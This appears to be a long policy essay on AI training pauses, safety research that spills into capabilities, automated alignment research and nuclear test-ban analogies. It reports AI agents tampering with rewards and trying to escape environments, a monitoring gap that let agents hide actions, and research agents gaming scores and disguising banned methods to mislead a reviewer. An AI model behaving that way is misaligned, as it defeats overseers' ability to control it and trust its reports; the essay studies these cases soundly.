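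Anthropic doesn't say whether alignment training was exempt from the pause, or whether pre-training continued. It also describes an experiment that would complicate any rule on training. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model then tried to break out of its environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour. The researchers could get that evidence only by using the kind of environments Anthropic was trying to remove. Anthropic gives no date for the experiment, so it may not have overlapped with the pause, but a strict ban on such environments would have prevented it.

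In April, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month, though it doesn't say that it stopped training. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards and security. All this probably slowed its work on new models for a while. But models learn more from tasks that work properly, so the repairs may well have made later training more effective.

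### Who checked

Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, during the summer pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It told the White House that it would delay Astra, but a White House official called the delay voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). None of the companies' August and early September posts describes an outsider confirming that training had stopped.

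Outsiders examined some of the safeguards. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents. Anthropic's own checks had missed a good deal because staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false alarms, and the company later admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment so severe.

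OpenAI announced the October restart 22 days after it happened. During that time, a rival government relying on public statements would have believed the pause was still in force. The delay was 12 to 18 per cent of the time Fithian thinks the company needed to train Astra.

Even people with complete access can be slow to stop a run. In August OpenAI told its staff to pause any activity that set off the most serious kind of alert, unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The run on 20 September should have stopped automatically but didn't, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

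### From weeks to years

These episodes do show that a frontier company can stop. OpenAI halted important training twice in one summer and still released its strongest model between the two halts. It complained of "great cost" and delays. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July hack cost $4 million to $15 million, while the chips for a run like Astra's would cost about $3 billion at the H100 price in the MIRI draft. The new monitoring will be a more lasting expense, adding roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers.

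The two general halts in training lasted about 25 days in total. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind, so OpenAI could stop that briefly with little fear of losing its lead to them. The halts did not show what OpenAI would do in the second year of a pause, with a rival about to overtake it. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February, months before its own incidents. It now distinguishes between one company putting safety ahead of speed and the whole field slowing down together, which it says needs coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify.

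The companies also had problems they could fix. Engineers can close a network gap in eleven days, but nobody knows how long it would take to show that a much stronger model is safe. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, but OpenAI conceded that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI resumed training three days later. Under a treaty, its safety case would also have to convince its rivals.

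## Safety methods that made models more capable

Several methods developed for safety have also made models more useful or cheaper to run. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one paper, process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning, served an alignment purpose and also produced higher test scores. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a less obvious case because it usually doesn't change the model.

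### Human feedback and InstructGPT

A model that has only been pre-trained may answer a question with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. OpenAI's alignment team wanted a model that did what the user meant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

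About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, trained on those rankings to predict people's preferences. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 more prompts.

Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3. The small model needs about 135 times less computation for each token, so this was very successful capabilities research by the usual definition (achieving the same ability with less computation). When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time.

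InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks such as summarising a document, it made things up in 21 per cent of its answers, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But when the prompt asked for something toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

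It's less clear that InstructGPT could do anything GPT-3 couldn't. It did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss known as an "alignment tax". The team recovered much of this loss by mixing some of the original pre-training into the last stage of training. Both models could answer questions about computer code, though GPT-3 needed more careful prompting. RLHF seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to reach. That distinction would matter little to customers, but it might matter to treaty officials, because a model's hidden abilities could be dangerous even if they were hard to use.

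A limit on computing power would have missed all of this work. The last stage of training for the largest InstructGPT took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than 2 per cent of the computation that went into GPT-3 and half the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. Only the draft's restrictions on research could have stopped the work.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017. He defended that work in a forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. In his view, researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they get the basic solutions working. More ambitious schemes, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a way to train models on expensive human judgements.

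He thought the commercial effect was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, found this hard to believe when ChatGPT was two months old and had an estimated 100 million users. He thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of this effect to RLHF. He also doubted that the method was inevitable. In the year and a half before ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused company to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from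 OpenAI.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT was a convenient product built on a stronger model than the original GPT-3, and that the public hadn't noticed how good such models had become. He argued that a chatbot trained on well-written conversations would have caused much the same excitement.

OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained by imitation and the other with a reward model, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But commenters pointed out that the models might also have differed in their training data. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its early users, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. However, he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

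Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Those guesses cover the whole product, so the share due to RLHF must be smaller. Neither man was neutral, since Christiano was defending his own research and Habryka had been arguing against it for two years.

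Most of the speed-up that Habryka describes came from investors, who were attracted by a popular product and paid for more AI research. A treaty that banned large training runs would prevent much of that speed-up, although a rich company could spend the money on lobbying to end the pause. The 135-fold saving on each token would remain, and it would still help anyone running AI researchers on a few hidden chips.

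Developers still train on preferences, but for narrower purposes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another AI model. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer could teach the model to exploit them. For mathematics and code, it relied on automatic checks instead.

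DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with a simplified version of the algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. But the original algorithm was a general-purpose one from 2017, so this is weak evidence that alignment research led to reasoning models.

### Rewarding each step

A trainer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems can check its final answers or check every line of its working. A program can easily compare answers with a key, but this method also rewards a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Checking every line, known as process supervision, bases the reward on each step. Many alignment researchers prefer it because it encourages reasoning that people can follow and leaves the model less to gain from tricks that only make the result look good.

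Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two approaches at OpenAI. They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions line by line and paid people to label each line as good, bad or ambiguous. The labellers stopped at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model was trained to predict these labels. A solution's score was the estimated chance that every step was right, calculated by multiplying the estimates for each step. If a solution has ten steps and each looks 95 per cent likely to be right, it scores 60 per cent. If one of those steps instead looks only 10 per cent likely to be right, the score falls to 6 per cent.

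A second reward model learned only whether final answers were right. The researchers then gave both reward models many solutions to the same problem and counted how often the one each ranked highest was correct. The step-by-step model succeeded on 78.2 per cent of 500 difficult problems. The researchers also tried more than 200 questions from recent school and competition exams:

| Way of choosing a solution | Calculus | Chemistry | Physics | Maths competitions | All questions |
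|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 86.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 53.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 68.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% | 49.1% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 80.0% | 71.7% | 82.2% | 32.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. Supervising the steps again gave better results. Their explanation is that when a label says only that a long solution is wrong, the model has to infer where the error is, whereas step labels give the location of the first error.

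Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They hoped this would persuade developers to adopt it, though they said nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. An earlier study of easier problems found little difference between process and outcome supervision in how often final answers were correct.

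The researchers tested only how well a reward model could choose among finished solutions, and deliberately didn't use its rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. But they did give all their models extra training on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text to improve their mathematical reasoning. An official reviewing the project would have found both a safety method and ordinary capabilities work.

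The reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, may not have grown out of this paper. DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but none for the quality of the steps. Its score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

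DeepSeek had also tried process rewards, which *DeepSeek-R1* lists among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, the developers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and human labels were too slow to collect in bulk. Models also learned to exploit the reward model, so the developers would have had to keep retraining it. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and that process rewards are good for ranking finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested. OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained its first reasoning model, so process supervision may have contributed more to that model.

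If an official had restricted process supervision in 2023 because of OpenAI's scores, safety researchers would have lost a promising method, while developers would have remained free to use final-answer rewards, which produced DeepSeek's much larger gain. Safety research can also help developers by showing them what fails. DeepSeek cites a 2022 study of how models come to exploit reward models, a major concern of alignment researchers. That study may have helped DeepSeek abandon an unworkable approach sooner, although the citation isn't proof that it did.

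Researchers are still developing process rewards, often simply to get better answers, as the title of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) shows. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses one framework to train step-by-step reward models for both mathematics and alignment goals that no program can check. Others have extended the method to agents, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which warns that models can still game these rewards. Researchers also still use OpenAI's 2023 labels. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a model to check mathematical proofs line by line, compares its results with those of a model trained on them.

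### From looking inside a model to designing a new one

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model arrives at its answers. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, small parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned Mrs Dalloway and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed "Mrs" last time and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway". The study itself didn't make any model better. Anthropic hoped that this kind of knowledge would eventually help people find safety problems in models.

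People designing alternatives to the transformer soon found a use for research on induction heads. A transformer looks back over the whole text as it writes, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but can lose the exact words. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced a state-space design called H3, used two small tests to investigate why such models were worse at language than transformers. The induction-head test required a model to recall what had followed a special symbol, and the associative recall test required it to remember several pairs of symbols.

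Existing state-space models did badly on the tests, so the designers built a new layer, H3, that could pass them. On associative recall, H3 scored 99.8 per cent, compared with 86 and 78 for two older designs and 100 for a transformer's attention mechanism. The designers report that lessons from the tests also improved performance on real text.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary citation, because the tests shaped H3's design. Still, the designers might have found the weakness without Anthropic's work. Associative recall measures nearly the same ability as the induction-head test, and the idea that a language model should remember a name doesn't depend on looking inside a transformer. There is also no estimate of how much worse H3 would have been without the induction-head test.

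The later citations are weaker evidence that interpretability research advanced capabilities. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) credits the task to Olsson and colleagues and proves that some state-space model can solve it for any input. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (October 2025) evaluates another new design on a version of the task, which by then was a routine test for new architectures. Designers who use the task benefit from interpretability research, but perhaps only by having a way to test their designs.

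The MIRI draft would allow the original study but would be much more likely to restrict the work on H3, which aimed at a more efficient design for general-purpose models. Different groups did the work, so a law could permit one project and forbid the other. However, a secret laboratory could still build on the published study.

### How much the overlap matters

Critics of today's safety research argue that much of it solves AI companies' commercial problems. Customers want models that follow instructions, stay on task and don't embarrass them. A more reliable model earns more, and the money pays for bigger training runs. The critics' best example is InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their paper on it that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They also wrote that spending more on alignment was a better investment than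 training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

Christiano, defending this research, expects safety researchers' accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thinks others would have developed the useful methods before long. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that, if so, the safety benefits would have come anyway too, and the research was neutral at best. Christiano replied that it matters to do things sooner and in a different way. That is fair, but it applies equally to the harm, because a capability that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare for it.

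While everybody is racing, the defenders seem to have the better case. Habryka estimated that even ChatGPT, by his account the most successful AI product up to then, had an effect of only weeks. Process supervision and induction heads probably had less. These examples are also famous because they had results, and many safety papers have no visible effect on capabilities. But companies keep their best methods secret, so there may have been some spillover that outsiders can't see.

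During a pause, safety researchers could no longer defend spillover from their work into capabilities by saying that it is a small share of capabilities research. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety is a tenth of all AI research and that a fifth of safety research also advances capabilities. During a race, spillover would then be about 2 per cent of all the work that advances capabilities. During a pause that everyone obeyed, it would be all of that work, because the rest would have stopped. A safety team also couldn't say that somebody else would have made the same discovery, since capabilities researchers would be breaking the law if they tried.

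The argument that the safety benefits outweigh the danger from added capability would still apply during a pause. It could even get stronger, because for people like Amodei those benefits are the reason to pause. But that argument alone would have to justify the work. A safety team would need to show that its project was likely to reduce the danger by more than the new capability increased it, which few researchers have to do today. Even people who know the work on RLHF well still disagree, years later, about whether it met that standard.

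### Spillover without relabelling

In these cases, capability gains seem to have been a side effect of safety research, rather than the work being capabilities research relabelled as safety. The InstructGPT team put its comparison with GPT-3 in the paper's abstract, and Lightman and colleagues cited their better scores as a reason to adopt process supervision. People trying to disguise capabilities research would be unlikely to publicize such gains. Christiano had also been writing about the ideas behind RLHF since 2015, long before OpenAI sold a chatbot.

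An embedded auditor might still have suspected that InstructGPT was capabilities work, because the team mainly measured whether people preferred its answers to prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. A product team would measure the same thing, but it was also a reasonable test of alignment, if alignment means doing what the user intended.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company deliberately relabelling capabilities research as safety work. This isn't very reassuring, because companies have had no general ban on capabilities research to get around. They have had a weaker motive, the wish to look responsible. Critics call the result "safetywashing", though they rarely accuse anyone of planning to deceive. Ren and colleagues, in a 2024 study of benchmarks, apply the term to safety tests whose scores mostly follow models' general ability.

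In a typical dispute, a critic complained that some projects in Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers were really capabilities research. A defender didn't mind that perhaps a sixth of the projects weren't primarily about safety and another sixth served both purposes, because much more money goes into capabilities anyway. The critic then added that the researchers probably hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The defender conceded that the proportions would look different during a ten-year pause that banned capabilities research.

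Others in that dispute thought it was a mistake to look for intent. Researchers at a company that profits from better models may sincerely come to believe that the most profitable safety project is also the most important one. A treaty that punished only deliberate relabelling would not cover them, and inspectors who read their private messages would find earnest discussion of safety.

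## When AI systems do the safety research

Anthropic's fellowship also produced a study in which AI agents did nearly all the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to make other models behave better. They first published it in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the results more accurately because it drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

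### How the agents worked

The agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in small models that anyone can download, with two to seven billion parameters. Seven of these were lying under pressure, making things up, agreeing with users' mistakes, sounding sure when unsure, showing social bias, giving away private information and seeking power. The other three were complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training), obeying instructions hidden in documents, and satisfying a task's scoring rule instead of doing what the user wanted.

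For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit its code to a monitor. The monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip to train the target model. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to read.

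Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If training raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises a poor result on any one test. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 5 per cent on a third scores 32 per cent, and a method that fails to improve even one test scores zero.

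The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always under Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents needed several tests to find methods that also worked on other tests. When they had only one test for hidden instructions, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test and 2 per cent on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

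### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures, to propose training methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

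The study doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could test their ideas and revise them. The agents' reported score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the results on all the safety tests while passing a check on the model's general ability. The researchers might have seen what was wrong after a single trial run.

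Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger than it was. For deception, it compares the agents' 85 per cent with 20 per cent for the humans, but the human figure is the average for six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Still, 30 further runs that began with a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so the agents seem to need little guidance on problems like these.

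### One set of skills for both kinds of research

An agent that can do this work can also do capabilities research. It has to read papers, propose an experiment, write training code and use the results to choose the next experiment, whether the aim is a more honest model or one that is better at physics. Anthropic has published the software that organised the agents' work. To use it for capabilities research, somebody would mainly have to replace the safety tests with physics tests.

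Anthropic already runs a similar loop on a capabilities problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

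Outsiders can easily confuse safety work with capabilities work. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* presents the safety study as a possible step toward recursive self-improvement, and describes MMLU as one of the safety tests on which the agents were raising scores. MMLU tests general knowledge, and Chen and colleagues used it only to check that the target models weren't getting worse.

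This overlap makes automated research the hardest kind of safety research to exempt. An official deciding whether to exempt process supervision has one method to judge, but licensing a research agent means approving hundreds of methods that nobody has thought of yet. The agents in this study proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by repeating the experiments.

The check on general ability would not help the official much, because it looked only for losses. A method would fail only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the target model's score for following detailed instructions, though each drop was within the margin of error. A pause would need a check for gains, and one with the same tolerance could miss a gain of ten points.

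Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried something close to relabelling by disguising a banned plan to mislead the reviewer. One wanted to make its training data imitate a feature of a test, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the disguised methods reached the top three. But these agents wrote down what they were doing and didn't try very hard to avoid detection. A model that hid its intentions better could be much harder to catch.

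### What a pause would forbid

A project like this needs a capable model to do the research, other models to train, chips for both, and permission to try new methods. The three main proposals would forbid different parts of it.

| What the project needs | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing model to do the research | Allowed | Allowed on inference-only chips | Allowed |
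| A stronger research model later | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only in a scientific preserve | Forbidden from 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning small models | No approval needed below 10²² FLOP | Only in a scientific preserve | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning a frontier model | Allowed up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | Only in a scientific preserve | Forbidden |
| New training methods | Restricted if they would significantly raise capabilities | Allowed | Allowed on smaller models |

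Limits on computing power would hardly affect the study. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so half an hour of training on one takes some 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Together, the 1,601 runs take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval for a single run. The sixteen chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could do all the training in 50 hours.

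Under the draft, officials would therefore have to judge new methods. They could perhaps do this for a human team with a few ideas a year, but five agents that try 150 methods in two days would overwhelm them unless they used AI reviewers, as Chen and colleagues did.

The first row of the table is also less certain than it looks. Scher and colleagues would want controls on inference too once a model could substantially automate AI research. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict the models that the safety researchers were relying on.

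### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Judging whether such a model already exists requires some figures that only the companies have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of their own. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

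OpenAI cautions that somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents did very little high-level planning. It also expects research as a whole to speed up less than these numbers suggest, because the parts that are hardest to automate will slow down the rest.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems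 to work on.

According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent in the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August. Researchers moved chips to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. Under a treaty that banned only capabilities research, companies would have whole data centres to redirect, and automated safety research could fill them. Running a thousand agents day and night for a year would cost $35 million at $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for their experiments. The same money would pay for about 117 researchers at $150 an hour. Any spillover into capabilities would then come from a far larger safety programme than people could run alone.

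### Would a short pause be enough?

People who want to exempt this research from a pause hope it could make the pause much shorter. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Their AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem much like the one people would face when supervising AI smarter than themselves. The goal was for the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap to that level in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

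If agents could do as well on the harder problems, a pause of a year or two might allow as much alignment research as people would otherwise do in decades. Governments would also find a short pause easier to accept and maintain. In Gan's main example, cooperation becomes unsustainable after less than 19 months, so a treaty that forbade automated safety research might collapse before people finished the research themselves.

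MIRI replies that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but that relying on it would be "an irresponsible gamble". Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could quickly work out how to align superintelligence. More capable systems would have a better chance, but someone would have to build them first, and they would be more dangerous. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to control them well enough to get useful work from them. MIRI thinks that neither is likely and that either would be hard to verify. Even if alignment were easy, governments would need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

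Doubt about whether AI systems can do safety research is a good reason not to promise a short pause, but it isn't a reason to stop existing models from trying. If they visibly fail, the pause can continue. Doubt about whether their work can be trusted is more serious. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the research could go wrong even without sabotage. In much of alignment research, people can't easily tell good work from bad, so an AI system could produce a convincing argument for safety with a critical error that nobody notices. During a pause, such an argument could persuade governments to resume development.

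Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had established tests, partly to avoid this danger, and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. That was a sensible place to start, but governments would need answers to the harder questions before ending a pause. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. Slow progress on alignment is less dangerous if capabilities work has really stopped, but it makes a short pause less likely to be enough.

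### Could a frozen model do the work?

The safest version of this exemption would let existing models do safety research but forbid improving them. The study offers some support for this version, because nobody changed Opus 4.8 while it worked. The agents built on earlier attempts by reading their own notes, each other's results and the survey of published research. In a trial on models that agree with users' mistakes, agents that couldn't see each other's results closed 17 per cent of the gap instead of 23, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

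A model may be able to help align one slightly stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on a general index of capability to Sonnet's 156. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some training related to alignment, and Sonnet was working to improve that version's score on the same audit that produced these figures. The difference in capability between the two models is also small compared with the difference between today's models and superintelligence.

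A frozen model might also stop making useful progress. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did as well as the top-ranked method when tested with Petri. The agents had kept raising their test scores without making the model measurably safer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tests or the small target models may have limited progress, but they haven't run the experiments that would check this.

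A model can become a better researcher even if its parameters are frozen, because developers can give it better tools, better instructions and a growing library of results. These improvements could also help with capabilities research, and a rule against training would not cover them.

Researchers could test whether a frozen model is good enough by giving it alignment problems that people had solved but not published, including some with an attractive wrong answer. The model would have to find the right answers and admit when it had none. Researchers would also have to check that its solutions last, since Chen and colleagues didn't test whether theirs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Inspectors could check whether the system was improving by repeating Anthropic's speed test every few months with all the notes and tools attached. If a system that sped up the training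 code 52-fold at the start of a pause managed 100-fold a year later, it would have become better at capabilities research without any change to the model.

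## Safety tests under the nuclear test bans

Nuclear weapons scientists dealt with mixed-purpose research long before AI researchers did. While the United States halted nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, its laboratories quietly set off tiny chain reactions to find out whether their warheads were safe. In the 1990s, governments negotiating a permanent ban had to decide whether to allow such experiments, and eventually prohibited them.

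### The Los Alamos experiments

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary high explosive, which squeezes uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. To work properly, the explosive must go off at many points at once. In a plane crash it may go off at only one. A warhead is "one-point safe" if such an accident produces almost no nuclear yield (energy from nuclear reactions). Under the American standard, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must be less than one in a million.

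Early bombs mostly kept the explosive and the nuclear material apart until use. In the mid-1950s designers turned to smaller "boosted" warheads, in which the fusion of a little hydrogen gas makes fission much more efficient. In these warheads it was difficult, and sometimes impossible, to keep the parts separate. The United States suspended testing on 31 October 1958. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a declassified Los Alamos report, says that two of the laboratory's designers warned the next June that a warhead's safety seemed to depend on exactly where the detonation began, so earlier tests might have missed the dangerous spots. The safety of four weapons already in service was in doubt.

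Los Alamos could no longer test a whole warhead, so it proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, so named because the metal flows like a liquid under pressure. Researchers would put so little nuclear material in the device that no reaction could occur, then add slightly more each time until they detected a faint one. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted to be sure President Eisenhower understood the plan, because the staff had to believe their work was "honest and consistent with established national policy". Eisenhower approved it after officials told him that no yield would exceed one pound. Bradbury learned from a message of 31 December 1959 that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Two days earlier Eisenhower had said publicly that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but probably few people realized that these included hydronuclear experiments.

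Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, beginning on 12 January 1960, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. By April 1960 Los Alamos had answered the most urgent questions without exceeding a yield of about a thousandth of a pound of TNT, or half a gram. The largest yield in the whole Los Alamos programme was four-tenths of a pound.

The safety tests did lead to safer weapons. Los Alamos modified one of the weapons whose safety was in doubt, and when a B-52 crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosive in one of its bombs went off without a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the change. But the laboratory could make the change only because it happened to have fully tested the safer version before the moratorium. For another weapon, researchers designed a safe version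 but couldn't find out whether it worked until testing resumed.

Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country which relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a test ban. Weapons scientists had an interest in that conclusion, but their example supports it. An exemption may let researchers find a danger but not do the further work needed to remove it.

Talks on a permanent ban had broken down over on-site inspections, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

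### What a tiny explosion teaches

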